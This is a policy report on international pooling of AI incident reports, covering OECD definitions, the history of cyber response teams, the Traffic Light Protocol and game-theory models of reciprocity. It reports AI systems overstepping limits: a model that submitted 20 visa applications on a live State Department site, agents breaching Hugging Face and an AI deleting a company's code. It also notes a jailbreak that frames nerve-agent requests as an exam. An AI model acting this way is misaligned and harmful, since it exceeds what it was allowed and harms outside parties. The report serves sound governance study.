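# Proposals for governments to pool AI incident reports internationally

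## What AI incident reports are and what governments would pool

An AI incident report describes an event in which an artificial intelligence system caused harm or came close to it. It typically sets out what the system did, who was harmed, what went wrong and how the people in charge responded. Companies write many of these reports. At the end of November 2026 they still largely decided how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). The incidents they do report usually go no further than a regulator at home. Since 2023 governments, international organisations and researchers have proposed ways for states to share these reports, as states already do in civil aviation and nuclear power. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, argued to other leaders in October 2026 that the lessons of a serious incident should not stay in one country or one company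 (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026).

The proposals are easy to confuse because people use "incident reporting" to mean a company's published safety procedures, a shared archive of past failures, or an urgent call from one government to another. A government whose companies publish their procedures may still have no shared archive and no contact in another government for urgent calls.

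### Incidents, hazards and near misses

International proposals tend to start from the definitions of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as any event in which developing or using an AI system, or a malfunction in one, leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be to people's health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human rights and certain other legal rights, or to property, communities and the environment. This broad definition treats psychological harm as harm to health and financial loss as harm to property, and it covers deliberate misuse as well as malfunctions. It would clearly include a case mentioned in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025),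 in which an AI system accidentally deleted all of a company's code.

An AI hazard is a circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet done so. For example, a developer might discover that its model will explain how to make a nerve agent to anyone who words the request as a chemistry exam. This weakness is a hazard even if nobody has tried to exploit it.

A near miss is an event in which luck or a safeguard narrowly prevented harm. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, disclosed in October 2026. Testers had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted 20 visa applications there. The applications were incomplete, and the department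 processed none of them.

The OECD classifies near misses as hazards, while Wei and Heim count them as incidents. So does the AI Incident Database, a public collection whose definition includes any "near harm event", as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes. Many legal definitions require confirmed harm. If two governments merged their files, one set could therefore contain many near misses and the other none. Excluding near misses would be a poor solution. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. AI incidents may not follow the same ratio, but if they come close, most of the available lessons would come from events that caused no harm.

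### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) draws a second set of distinctions. The Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, published the brief because it thought people were treating three different activities as one.

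The Forum uses "information sharing" to mean the continuous exchange of findings and warnings among developers, researchers and governments, before any particular incident, in order to learn and prevent harm. Incident reporting begins when an event crosses a defined threshold and a company formally notifies an authority, usually because a law or order requires it. The notice goes one way, and its purpose is oversight. Incident response is the work of containing the damage and recovering from it in real time, and the company's own engineers, lawyers and security staff do most of it. The Forum points out that requiring companies to report incidents does not create the capacity to respond to them, so an authority may receive reports but have nobody able to act on them.

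The Forum has an interest in where these lines are drawn, because its members would have to file the compulsory reports. It advises that near misses and early warning signs mostly belong in voluntary sharing. (The Forum runs its own sharing scheme and told a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, that it takes no part in mandatory reporting.) Still, Wei and Heim found that near-miss schemes in other industries also tend to be voluntary, and that the literature agrees that people should not be punished for reporting their own near misses. The Forum also warns that companies will hold back in a sharing scheme if what they disclose there can trigger a duty to report. That seems right, and the problem is probably worse when governments pool reports, since a company that shares information with one government cannot know which foreign regulators will see it.

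### Why one country's system falls short

A company can build a model in one country and run it on servers in a second, and the model can do harm in a third. Each government then has only part of the evidence. The first can question the developer, the second can get access to the servers, and the third can talk to the victims. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for developers. A developer may see a model help someone with a weapon, or see that a model has been copied, but not see the resulting harm because it occurs outside the developer's systems.

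The Hugging Face case illustrates how uneven the record can be. AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, officials in California, OpenAI's home state, said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for a compulsory report, but OpenAI did notify authorities in the European Union. The public learned of this and similar breaches from the companies involved, independent researchers and government evaluators, and most other governments probably relied on the same sources. The visa episode stayed a domestic matter only because the live form belonged to the State Department. If it had belonged to a foreign ministry, an American company would have had a near miss on another country's computers.

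Public databases fill part of the gap. The OECD runs a monitor that uses language models to sort through news coverage for incidents and hazards (*Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*), so it misses failures the press doesn't cover. In *Message Incoming*, a proposal for a voluntary reporting hub in the United States, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) judged that the incidents that become public are likely a small fraction of the total. Wei and Heim add that the independent databases often lack the detail needed to learn how to prevent a repeat. Companies and, increasingly, the authorities they report to hold this missing detail, which only governments could pool.

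Countries would still need their own reporting systems. Wei and Heim note that the International Atomic Energy Agency generally expects a country to have a national system before it joins the agency's international one. The national system then filters which reports are passed on, so that the international system holds cases from which others can learn.

### Five choices

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, and sorted the systems along seven dimensions:

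- the policy goal
- who submits and who receives reports
- the type of incident (safety, security or rights)
- how far the risk has materialised, from a hazard to actual harm
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
- whether reporters stay anonymous
- what the recipient does afterwards

The seven dimensions were meant for national systems. For arrangements between states, they reduce to five choices: who belongs, what members share, how fast they share it, whether sharing is compulsory, and who may see the result. Speed is not one of the seven, but the Forum's brief treats it as one of the main differences between its three activities.

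Membership can range from two states to nearly all of them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists membership criteria among the questions a sharing body for AI security would have to settle. Each new member contributes records but might also misuse the shared ones.

Members can share as little as a brief notice that a certain kind of model failed in a certain way on a certain date. They can also share a technical account of how the failure came about, or a fix, which lets the recipient protect itself, sometimes without learning much about the original failure. The right mix depends on the case. Wei and Heim observe that details of a security flaw can help attackers, whereas other developers need the details of a safety hazard. They also observe that engineers can patch a security flaw, while a model's unsafe behaviour is probabilistic and harder to remove. Members will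 therefore have no fix to share for some AI incidents.

A warning is most useful in the first hours, when nobody yet understands the cause. The Forum objects to deadlines that demand findings before an investigation can be finished, because they produce unreliable reports. Wei and Heim suggest phased reporting for severe incidents, with a short first notice soon after discovery and the details later. States could also report to each other in phases, even though their national deadlines vary.

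In the industries that Wei and Heim examined, mandatory reporting mostly covers severe harm, and voluntary schemes cover other incidents. The results of voluntary schemes vary widely. The American aviation scheme has received more than two million reports since 1975. It is run by NASA, which has no power over the airlines and removes identifying details. A railway scheme on the same model, also run by NASA, attracted 23 of some 800 companies. A mandatory scheme between states would depend on a treaty or similar commitment, usually with no regulator above the parties to enforce it.

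Access to reports is usually partial. Croxton and colleagues propose that government agencies see sensitive details of an AI system and the public get a less detailed version. Contributors who share a redacted copy of their report with others would keep fuller access to other contributors' reports. *AI Security Priorities* suggests anonymising or aggregating records before they circulate. A scheme can also limit how information is used. Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use what they receive from one another only for a fixed list of safety and security purposes.

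The remaining dimension, the policy goal, governs all of these. Wei and Heim found few systems that serve both learning and accountability, since people who expect a fine keep quiet. Relations between states add a further goal, warning, which is hard to combine with learning because a warning has to go out before anyone has learned much. Sorted by goal, the international arrangements come apart into pooling, notification and public description of practice. Pooling means that several governments put incident records into a shared store, or exchange them routinely, so that all can learn from them. Notification means that one government promptly tells another about a particular serious incident. In a public description of practice, a company explains how it handles incidents in general. Real proposals mix the settings, but the typical ones are these:

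| | Pooling | Notification | Description of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | Governments with records to exchange | Two or more states with named contacts | Companies that choose to publish |
| What passes | A technical account and any fix | A headline and protective advice | Policies and procedures |
| How fast | Weeks or months | Hours or days | On a publishing schedule |
| Compulsory? | Often voluntary | Most useful as a firm commitment | Usually voluntary |
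| Who sees it | Members, perhaps in tiers | A few officials | Anyone |

### One theft, three channels

Suppose intruders copy the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model and try to strip out its safeguards. The developer is in one country, the servers were in another, and nobody knows where the copy is. Under the OECD's definitions, this is probably a hazard at first, because the stolen system has not yet harmed anyone.

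The developer's government would have to notify its counterparts on the day the theft was discovered. It would tell them how capable the stolen model is, roughly when it was taken, what kinds of misuse to watch for and whom to contact. It would say little about how the intruders got in, partly because investigators would not know and partly because a description might help other thieves. Gomez and colleagues include the theft of weights in a short list of events that should be escalated directly to the international level, even if no harm has been confirmed. They reason that the time for action is short, that the damage may be irreversible and that no single party can see both the risk and its results.

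A pool would receive its record of the theft perhaps three months later. The record, possibly with the company's name removed, would explain which account or machine the intruders used to get in, which controls failed, how long the copying went unnoticed and what has since closed the gap. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes 29 criteria for such records, seven of them mandatory. Another country's government could use the record to ask its own developers whether they have the same weakness, but it would come too late to help anyone harmed by the stolen model in the first week.

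The company's public description of its practice might say that it restricts access to weights, keeps a response team on call and rehearses for a breach. All of this could still be true after the theft. A reader could usefully compare the company with its rivals and notice if it had no plan, but would not learn that the plan had failed. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an assessment of national arrangements, therefore scores a country's disclosure rules separately from its channels for incidents and near misses.

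The main proposals can be sorted the same way. The G7 countries issued the Hiroshima code in October 2023, and its companion reporting framework collects descriptions of practice. The OECD says companies submit these reports so that others can compare their measures against risk. The proposals nearest to pooling are a UN advisory body's 2023 call for a global reporting system, plans since 2024 to use the international network of AI safety institutes, the OECD's common incident format of February 2025 and Wong's pilot of October 2026. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of 2025 favours threat sharing and emergency response. The mechanism that the United States proposed to China in September 2026 is meant for notification, according to SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026), and the two governments agreed on an incident channel that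 same month.

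## How national cyber response teams came to share incidents, 1988–2026

Computer security teams have warned each other across borders since the late 1980s, and their arrangements are probably the closest working model for sharing AI incidents. The teams are usually called CERTs, short for computer emergency response teams. A national CERT handles cyber incidents for its country and deals with its counterparts abroad. European law calls them CSIRTs.

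### From the Morris worm to a global forum

On 2 November 1988 a self-copying program written by Robert Morris, a graduate student, began to spread across the internet. It infected about 6,000 of the 60,000 connected computers within 24 hours, according to Purdue cyberTAP's *Do you know what the Morris worm is?* (2024). Scientists at American universities and research centres fought it for two days by phoning and emailing people they knew. Slayton and Clarke's *Trusting Infrastructure* (2020) recounts that they sometimes wondered whether a patch they had received was another virus. DARPA, the US military's research agency, then set up a permanent team at Carnegie Mellon University, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). The Defense Department announced it on 6 December, and the team received its first call that night.

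Other teams followed, mostly in US government agencies, but they did not work well together. When the WANK worm spread through another computer network in October 1989, experts at different sites analysed it separately, and small errors in their analyses kept them from realising it was the same worm. FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, traces its founding in 1990 to this failure. It began with 11 teams, nine of them from US government agencies.

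FIRST became international slowly. When NIST announced it in *Response Group Formed to Handle International Computer and Network Security Problems* (1993), it had 21 teams, five European and the rest American. Slayton and Clarke count 59 members in September 1996, 42 of them American. Japanese and Korean teams joined in 1998, South American teams in 2002 and African teams in 2010. By 2017 the forum had 387 teams in 83 countries, according to FIRST (2017), and in 2026 SecurityBrief UK reported more than 837 teams in 115 countries. Many of these are companies, including Google and Airbus.

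The Americans had a practical reason to help foreign teams get started, because hackers abroad were attacking American networks. In 1991 two people in Denmark tried to get into NASA computers. NASA contacted CERT/CC and the computing centre that ran the Danish academic network, and the centre identified the hackers with help from CERT/CC and the Danish police. Denmark's academic network had its own response team by the end of that summer. Australian universities formed a team in 1993 after hackers used their machines to attack American and European government sites. NASA was subsidising Australia's internet link at the time, so doing nothing could have cost the universities research money.

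Teams that join FIRST decide for themselves which incidents to share. Applicants describe whom they serve, how they operate and how others can reach them securely, and members must publish their contact details, as BCS's *Transforming cyber incident response* notes. This voluntary approach proved slow in March 1999. As the Melissa virus spread around the world, FIRST asked its members how badly it had hit them, and collecting their answers took almost four days.

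### Regional bodies and the EU's network

Many teams found it easier to trust their neighbours. European teams first tried a central hub, EuroCERT, which ran as a pilot from 1997 to 1999. The teams never agreed on whether it should respond to incidents or only pass on messages, and it closed after some complained that it was too top-down and competed with their own work. They replaced it with a more modest service, Trusted Introducer, which lists teams and checks whether they meet agreed standards. It had accredited eight teams by the end of 2001 and 48 by 2006.

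The Asia Pacific Computer Emergency Response Team (APCERT), which started in February 2003 with 15 teams from 12 economies, is the more encouraging precedent for cooperation between rivals. Nationalist hackers in China and Korea often attacked Japanese networks in those years, yet the Chinese, Japanese and Korean CERTs held a joint exercise in 2004, a year before their governments formally agreed that they should cooperate. The exercises have continued, and Digital News Asia's *APCERT completes drill on evolving threats and financial fraud* lists China, India and Japan among the 20 economies that took part in 2016. Pakistan's national team joined APCERT in February 2026, according to ProPakistani's *Pakistan Joins Asia Pacific Cyber Response Network* (2026). Politics can still break such ties, as when FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine.

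The European Union went further and wrote sharing into law with *Directive (EU) 2016/1148* (2016), known as the first NIS directive. The directive created the CSIRTs Network, which brings together the national teams and the team that protects the EU's own institutions. Teams could choose whether to share non-confidential information about individual incidents. A team whose country might be affected by an incident could ask to discuss it, but any other team could refuse to contribute if contributing might prejudice an investigation.

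In 2022 the European Union replaced this law with a second directive, NIS2. The network's tasks now include exchanging relevant information about incidents, near misses, threats and vulnerabilities, and the list no longer mentions a right to refuse. When a significant incident concerns two or more member states, national authorities must tell the other affected states "without undue delay", although the words "where appropriate" leave them some discretion. Something like a duty to notify thus arrived 34 years after the Morris worm, among states that already shared a legislature and a court. Article 17 allows for treaties that would let non-EU countries join some of the network's activities.

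### How a warning reaches a foreign CERT

The system depends on each country having a known contact point. Under NIS2, every EU member state has a single point of contact as well as its CERT, so that a foreign official does not have to work out which ministry or regulator to call.

Existing members vet new ones. FIRST's *Guidelines for the Membership Application Process* require two member teams to sponsor an applicant. One sponsor visits the applicant's offices, and both write letters of recommendation. The applicant also supplies encryption keys, which let other teams confirm that a message comes from it. The application then goes to every member for at least a week before the steering committee votes. APCERT's 2004 scheme was lighter and charged no fee. An applicant became a general member if the steering committee raised no objection within seven days, and needed a sponsor only for full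 membership.

Vetting gets a team into the room, but the sender still needs to control where each message goes next. For this, CERTs use a set of colour labels that the sender puts on the information. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines them as follows in version 2.0, released in August 2022:

| Label | Who may see the information | When a sender would use it |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who received it, such as the people at a meeting | Wider circulation would seriously endanger someone's privacy, reputation or operations |
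| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | Others must help to act on it, but it should go no further than their organisation |
| AMBER | People who need to know in the recipient's organisation and among its clients | Clients need it to protect themselves |
| GREEN | The recipient's professional community, but not through public channels | It would help peers to be aware of the problem |
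| CLEAR | Anyone | It carries little or no foreseeable risk of misuse |

For a national CERT, "clients" includes the organisations it serves in its own country. A recipient who wants to share more widely must ask the sender first. The labels are a convention among professionals, and FIRST says they are not a formal classification scheme and are not meant to affect freedom of information laws. They restrict only who sees the information, so they do not stop an authorised recipient from using a described weakness to attack someone.

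The most useful content is often a short list of indicators of compromise. These are traces that an attack leaves behind, such as the internet address that malicious software contacts or the digital fingerprint of an infected file. Software can read the list and block the addresses without anyone having to understand the attack. Agreeing on a common format was difficult. European teams began work on one, IODEF, in 2000, and it became an internet standard in 2007. By then it had so many optional fields that two teams had to agree separately on how to fill it in before they could use it.

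Suppose criminals break into a Finnish software company whose customers include hospitals in Portugal. Under Article 23 of NIS2, the company has 24 hours from noticing a significant incident to send the Finnish authorities an early warning. The warning indicates whether the company suspects a crime and whether the incident could affect other countries. The Finnish CERT replies within a day if possible, and gives advice if asked. Within 72 hours of noticing the incident, the company sends a fuller notification with a first assessment of the damage and any indicators of compromise it has found.

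The Finnish CERT can alert its Portuguese counterpart as soon as it sees that hospitals there may be at risk. It must protect the company's commercial interests, so it might leave out the company's name, list the addresses that the criminals used and mark the message AMBER. The Portuguese CERT passes the list to the hospitals, which block the addresses and search their records for earlier contact with them. At this stage nobody in Portugal needs to know how the criminals got in. The company explains the likely root cause in a final report due a month after the fuller notification.

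This process works much better for notification than for pooling. The Finnish contact point sends ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, anonymised and aggregated data every three months, and ENISA reports its findings to the network every six months. The network may discuss a case in more depth, but an unaffected country is not guaranteed to learn the root cause, which would be a serious gap in an AI pool.

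### What the evidence shows about usefulness

There is little evidence on how much harm this sharing prevents. Most available figures are counts of members or messages, and the number of messages can rise simply because there are more attacks.

Auditors have looked most closely at Automated Indicator Sharing, a free US government service that has passed machine-readable indicators between agencies, companies and some foreign partners since 2016. In 2020, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that participation and volume had grown, but that the indicators often lacked the context recipients needed to act on them. In a second audit in 2024, the inspector general found that the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because one federal agency had stopped contributing over security concerns. Evidently, most of the service's content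 had come from very few of its hundreds of participants.

The European record is also mixed. When the European Commission proposed NIS2 in December 2020, four years after the CSIRTs Network began, it listed poor joint awareness of threats and the lack of a joint crisis response among the main problems. Member states had until October 2024 to put the new rules into national law, but ENISA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026) reports that only 18 had notified full or partial adoption by the time of writing. ENISA also consulted 97 national experts from 26 member states, and incident reporting was one of the four areas in which they most needed support. Member states agreed on common reporting templates only in May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Network and Information Security Cooperation Group adopted common templates for incident reporting*.

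Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger (2026), in *Cyber Activity Balance 2025*, raise a different doubt, about whether crisis arrangements built around single large events are enough. Many cyber operations stay below the EU's threshold for a "large-scale" incident but together cause serious strain. Their database of politically significant operations contains 179 against EU targets in 2025, down from 211 the year before, yet the number of targets affected rose from 357 to 388. They link this to attacks on shared suppliers. In September 2025, for example, a breach at one supplier of airport software disrupted at least seven major European airports. These figures don't show whether sharing works, but they suggest a risk for AI. One widely used model could cause minor failures in thirty countries without any of them seeing an incident serious enough to report to the others.

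The best evidence in favour of sharing is that teams keep paying for it. Trusted Introducer no longer needed outside funding because European teams were willing to pay an annual fee, and FIRST's membership more than doubled between 2017 and 2026. Professionals with limited budgets presumably get something in return, though much of it may be knowing whom to phone. That would fit the early history, when teams relied heavily on personal acquaintance.

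### Channels between rival governments

A CERT can report a malicious internet address without saying who is behind it. Governments that suspect each other of cyberattacks need a more political conversation, and the United States has set up channels for this with both Russia and China.

In June 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed on three links for communicating about cyber threats. The two countries' CERTs would exchange technical information about malicious software. Officials would send urgent questions about cyber incidents through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two countries had used for arms-control messages since the 1980s. A direct telephone line would connect the White House's cybersecurity coordinator with a senior official of Russia's Security Council. The best-known use came on 31 October 2016, when the Obama administration sent a warning about interference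 in the US election through the nuclear centres, as The Washington Post reported at the time. The channel delivered the message, but the message was a protest to the suspected attacker rather than an exchange between technical teams working on a common problem.

In September 2015, Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that each government would respond promptly when the other asked for information or help with malicious cyber activity. Ministers would review the results twice a year, and a hotline would handle problems with these requests. Senior officials met three times by the end of 2016. In 2017, the Trump administration replaced these meetings with a broader dialogue on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which met once that year. The two governments have disclosed very little about calls on the hotline, so its value in an emergency is hard to judge.

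The United Nations has tried the same idea globally. In 2023 its members agreed to create a directory of contact points for cyber incidents, which opened in May 2024. Each state can name one diplomatic and one technical contact, and more than 100 states had named contacts by 2025. UN officials send test messages to check that the contacts respond. Listing a contact is voluntary and does not commit a state to report anything. There is little public information about the directory's use in real incidents, but it does tell cyber officials whom to call in other countries, which AI officials in most countries still don't know.

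### Which AI incidents would fit

The Portuguese hospitals could protect themselves because they received a list of addresses to block. Many AI incidents produce nothing comparable. If a recruitment model unfairly rejects disabled applicants, or a companion chatbot encourages a teenager to attempt suicide, there is no address or file fingerprint to send. The most a foreign government could do immediately is find out whether anyone in its own country uses the same system.

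Another difficulty is that often only the developer can repair a model. A CERT can tell hospitals to install a patch, but it can't retrain a model that runs on a foreign company's servers. CERTs already handle flaws in commercial software that only the manufacturer can fix, which weakens this objection. NIS2 requires each country to designate one CERT as an intermediary between the person who finds a flaw and the company responsible, and that CERT also helps to negotiate the date of disclosure. The new difficulty with AI would be that the intermediary may never be able to announce that the problem has gone, because, as Wei and Heim observed, unsafe behaviour in a model is probabilistic.

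Secrecy seems the harder problem. A blocked address is of little use to an attacker, but a report that includes a prompt for getting a model to explain how to make a nerve agent also gives its readers a way to misuse the model. A rival government could also learn how capable a model is from an account of what it did. CERTs face a similar problem with unpatched software flaws and usually withhold the details until a fix exists, but that would not work for an AI capability that no patch removes. The colour labels would not help much either, since they depend on trusting everyone who is allowed to read the message.

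These difficulties apply mainly to failures of AI safety. AI security incidents, in which someone breaks into an AI system or uses one to break into something else, fit existing channels much better. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, proposes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that governments start with security incidents. He writes that after eight years, the wider network of companies and governments he hoped would share incident data has not appeared. He blames liability, because companies avoid writing detailed records of harm that a plaintiff's lawyer could use, and governments that try to collect such records face opposition from powerful firms. Security reporting has decades of established practice and faces far less political opposition. NIS2 reflects this by providing that notifying an incident does not in itself increase a company's liability.

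McGregor writes about what each government should collect, but the argument is probably stronger for sharing across borders, because a new AI body would need years to build the contacts that CERTs already have. CERTs would have been well suited to handling the Hugging Face breach, since agents that break into a company's servers leave addresses and stolen credentials behind, just as human intruders do. The theft of model weights would also leave traces that other developers could search for. *AI Security Priorities* surveyed specialists, who ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among AI security measures and sixth in cost-effectiveness, although some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services.

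CERTs have begun to prepare for incidents involving AI. Taiwan's response team, TWCERT/CC, took part in an APCERT exercise on ransomware and generative AI in July 2025 (TWCERT/CC, 2025). National teams discussed incident response in the age of AI at a 2026 meeting in Denver, according to the Cybersecurity Agency of Montenegro's *Representatives of The Cybersecurity Agency at the annual Conference of FIRST* (2026). The APCERT exercise covered people misusing AI, but not a model causing damage that nobody intended.

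McGregor wants governments to start by labeling the data explicitly as AI security incidents, because forcing security methods onto other kinds of harm creates friction and slows adoption. He wants them to expand to all AI safety incidents only after they have built the capacity. Nothing in the history of CERTs suggests that this expansion would happen by itself, since after nearly four decades they still deal almost entirely with security. If the form in the visa episode had been a foreign ministry's, that country's CERT could have blocked the source and contacted Anthropic on the first day. But other developers would mainly want to know why the model went looking for a live form, and they could not learn that from a list of addresses.

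## Reciprocity, free-riding and the security dilemma in sharing incidents

Economists and political scientists explained why partners withhold useful information from each other long before anyone proposed an international pool of AI incident reports. The economists studied companies that could warn each other about computer break-ins, and the political scientists studied states that feared each other. In both settings, everyone could gain from cooperation, but each company or state could still find it cheaper or safer not to cooperate.

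### Why companies keep incidents to themselves

From 1998, the US government encouraged industries to set up information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) so that companies could tell each other about attacks and defences. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, asked whether companies had any reason to contribute.

In the model, two companies each choose what fraction of their security knowledge to share, and then how much to spend on security. Both spending and the partner's information make a breach less likely, although each extra dollar helps less than the one before. Each company tries to minimise its spending plus its expected losses. The result depends on the assumption that a partner's information partly replaces a company's own effort, so that the company gains less from its next dollar.

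Both companies would benefit if someone could force them to share. In one numerical example, companies that would spend 10 and 8 without sharing spend about 7 and 6 when they share some of what they know, and they remain exactly as secure. Their total of about 13 is still below the best total for the pair, about 15, because neither company considers how its spending benefits the other.

In the model, sharing has no direct cost, but if the companies can choose how much to share, the only equilibrium is that neither shares anything. When company A shares more, company B can spend less on its own security. B then has less knowledge to pass back, and A is worse off for having shared.

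Governments might behave in the same way. A ministry that received good incident reports from abroad could cut its own testing programme and would then have fewer findings to send back. But a report that a foreign model had deceived its testers, for example, might well prompt a government to test more.

Gordon and colleagues deliberately left out rivalry by assuming that a company neither gains nor loses when its partner suffers a breach. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, model two companies that sell similar products and compete on price. Sharing information exposes a company to a damaging leak, but it also reassures the other company's customers. The other company can then raise its prices, which relieves the pressure on the sharer to cut its own. As a result, closer competitors share more. If sharing reduces demand for the other company's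 product, neither company shares.

Governments don't compete on price, so the result doesn't imply that rival states will share more than friendly ones. The condition behind it is more useful here, which is that sharing has to increase something both rivals want. Public confidence in AI might qualify, since a serious accident in one country could put people off the technology everywhere.

The evidence on cyber sharing groups fits the pessimistic model fairly well, though it is thin. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an ISAC. Many of the companies that didn't notify an ISAC may never have joined one, so the survey is better evidence of non-reporting than of free-riding. The US government's indicator service, which has few active contributors, is a clearer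 case of free-riding, though some of the inactive participants may have had nothing worth sending.

### The security dilemma

States also worry that a partner may use the information against them. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes the general problem that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but despite British assurances of goodwill, the same navy could raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade.

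Incident reports show how models fail, so a government that studies them learns how to protect its own models and also how to attack other people's. Its request to another government for technical details may therefore look like spying even when it is sincere, and a refusal may look like an attempt to hide a dangerous capability.

Jervis analysed such situations with two games. In the stag hunt, hunters who work together catch a stag, which is what each of them wants most, but a hunter who expects someone else to wander off will chase a rabbit instead. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates, and if they play only once, both will defect. If governments are in a stag hunt, they prefer a full exchange to receiving reports for free, and mainly need reassurance that the others are contributing. Such reassurance would not solve a prisoner's dilemma,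 because governments that would rather receive reports and send none would only learn that there are contributions to exploit.

According to Jervis, the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma most strongly. A state can wait to see how its partner behaves only if it could survive being cheated; otherwise it has to assume the worst. Inspection helps, and so does breaking one large exchange into many small ones, because each side then risks little at a time. Two governments could start by sharing incidents whose details would do little damage in hostile hands. But inspection cannot guarantee that a friendly government will stay friendly, and a state cannot take back a report it has sent.

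### Reciprocity, with a worked illustration

Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit computer programs to play the game against each other over many rounds. The program that won both of his tournaments, tit for tat, cooperated in the first round and then copied its opponent's previous move. Such reciprocity works only if the players expect to meet again and each can see what the other did. Axelrod and Robert Keohane applied the idea to states in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985). They argued that cooperation depends largely on how far the players' interests overlap, how much the future matters to them and how many players there are. They also argued that reciprocity depends on the institutions within which states negotiate, and that perceptions are often decisive.

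The following model uses invented numbers for illustration. In each round, two states each have an incident that they can share or withhold. Sharing harms the sharer by an amount c, which covers embarrassment, legal trouble and the risk of misuse, and benefits the other state by an amount b. In this example, b is 10 and c is 4.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | A gains 6, B gains 6 | A loses 4, B gains 10 |
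| **A withholds** | A gains 10, B loses 4 | Neither gains anything |

A is better off by 4 if it withholds, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. In a single round, both therefore withhold and get nothing, although each would have got 6 if both had shared.

Now suppose that the states meet repeatedly and value a benefit in the next round at a fraction d of the same benefit today. Each shares until it catches the other withholding, then stops for good. A state that withholds saves c now but gives up b − c in every later round, a loss worth (b − c) × d/(1 − d) today. Both therefore keep sharing if that loss is at least c, which simplifies to d ≥ c/b. With these numbers d must be at least 0.4, and governments that expect to deal with each other for years should easily meet that condition.

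The calculation changes if withheld incidents usually stay hidden. Suppose that the other state discovers a withheld incident only with probability p. Withholding still saves c for certain, but now it puts the later benefits at risk only some of the time. The condition becomes:

d ≥ c / (c + p(b − c))

If p is 0.2, d must be at least 0.77. A government that expects to lose office, or expects the arrangement to collapse, might not value the future that highly. Near misses inside a company would probably be the hardest to detect, because foreigners have little chance of noticing them. Governments would probably also learn the most from pooling reports of these near misses.

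The model also assumes that no government is wrongly accused, which is optimistic. If one government counts near misses as incidents and the other doesn't, the first may mistake an honest omission for a breach. If it then stopped sharing permanently, a difference in definitions would end a working arrangement. A temporary suspension would do less damage after a mistake but would also be a weaker deterrent.

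Some reports bring help to the state that shares them. If a company's model weights have been stolen and may be abroad, other governments can look for them, warn likely targets and ask hosting companies to shut down copies. If the value of this help, s, exceeds the cost of sharing, c, the state gains by sharing even if others never share anything in return. If s is 5, the state has a net gain of 1. A smaller s still reduces the net cost of sharing and makes reciprocity easier to sustain.

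Emergency warnings should therefore be easier to sustain than pools for learning. By the time a pool receives a report, the sharer has usually contained the incident and needs no help, so s is close to zero. But a warning sent while a weakness is still open may endanger the sharer more than a report sent after it is fixed, so c may be higher too.

### Rivalry over relative gains

The analysis so far applies to states that care only about their own results. Joseph Grieco, in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), argued that theorists hopeful about international institutions had misunderstood how anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, discourages cooperation. In the realist view he defended, a state also considers whether its partner will gain more than it does, because the partner may later become an enemy.

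This makes sharing harder to sustain in two ways. The sharer counts part of the recipient's benefit as its own loss, and continued cooperation is worth less to each state because its rival gains too. In the illustration, suppose that each state counts half of the other's gains as its own losses, and half of the other's losses as its own gains. Even with perfect detection, d must then be at least 0.75 instead of 0.4. If each state subtracted all of the other's gain from its own, no amount of patience would be enough, because equal gains would cancel out.

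The incentive to share emergency warnings also weakens. With s at 5, a government no longer gains from warning a rival without expecting warnings in return, because its own small gain doesn't make up for the rival's larger one. Reciprocity could still sustain the warnings if d were at least 0.42, and warnings remain easier to sustain between rivals than pooling.

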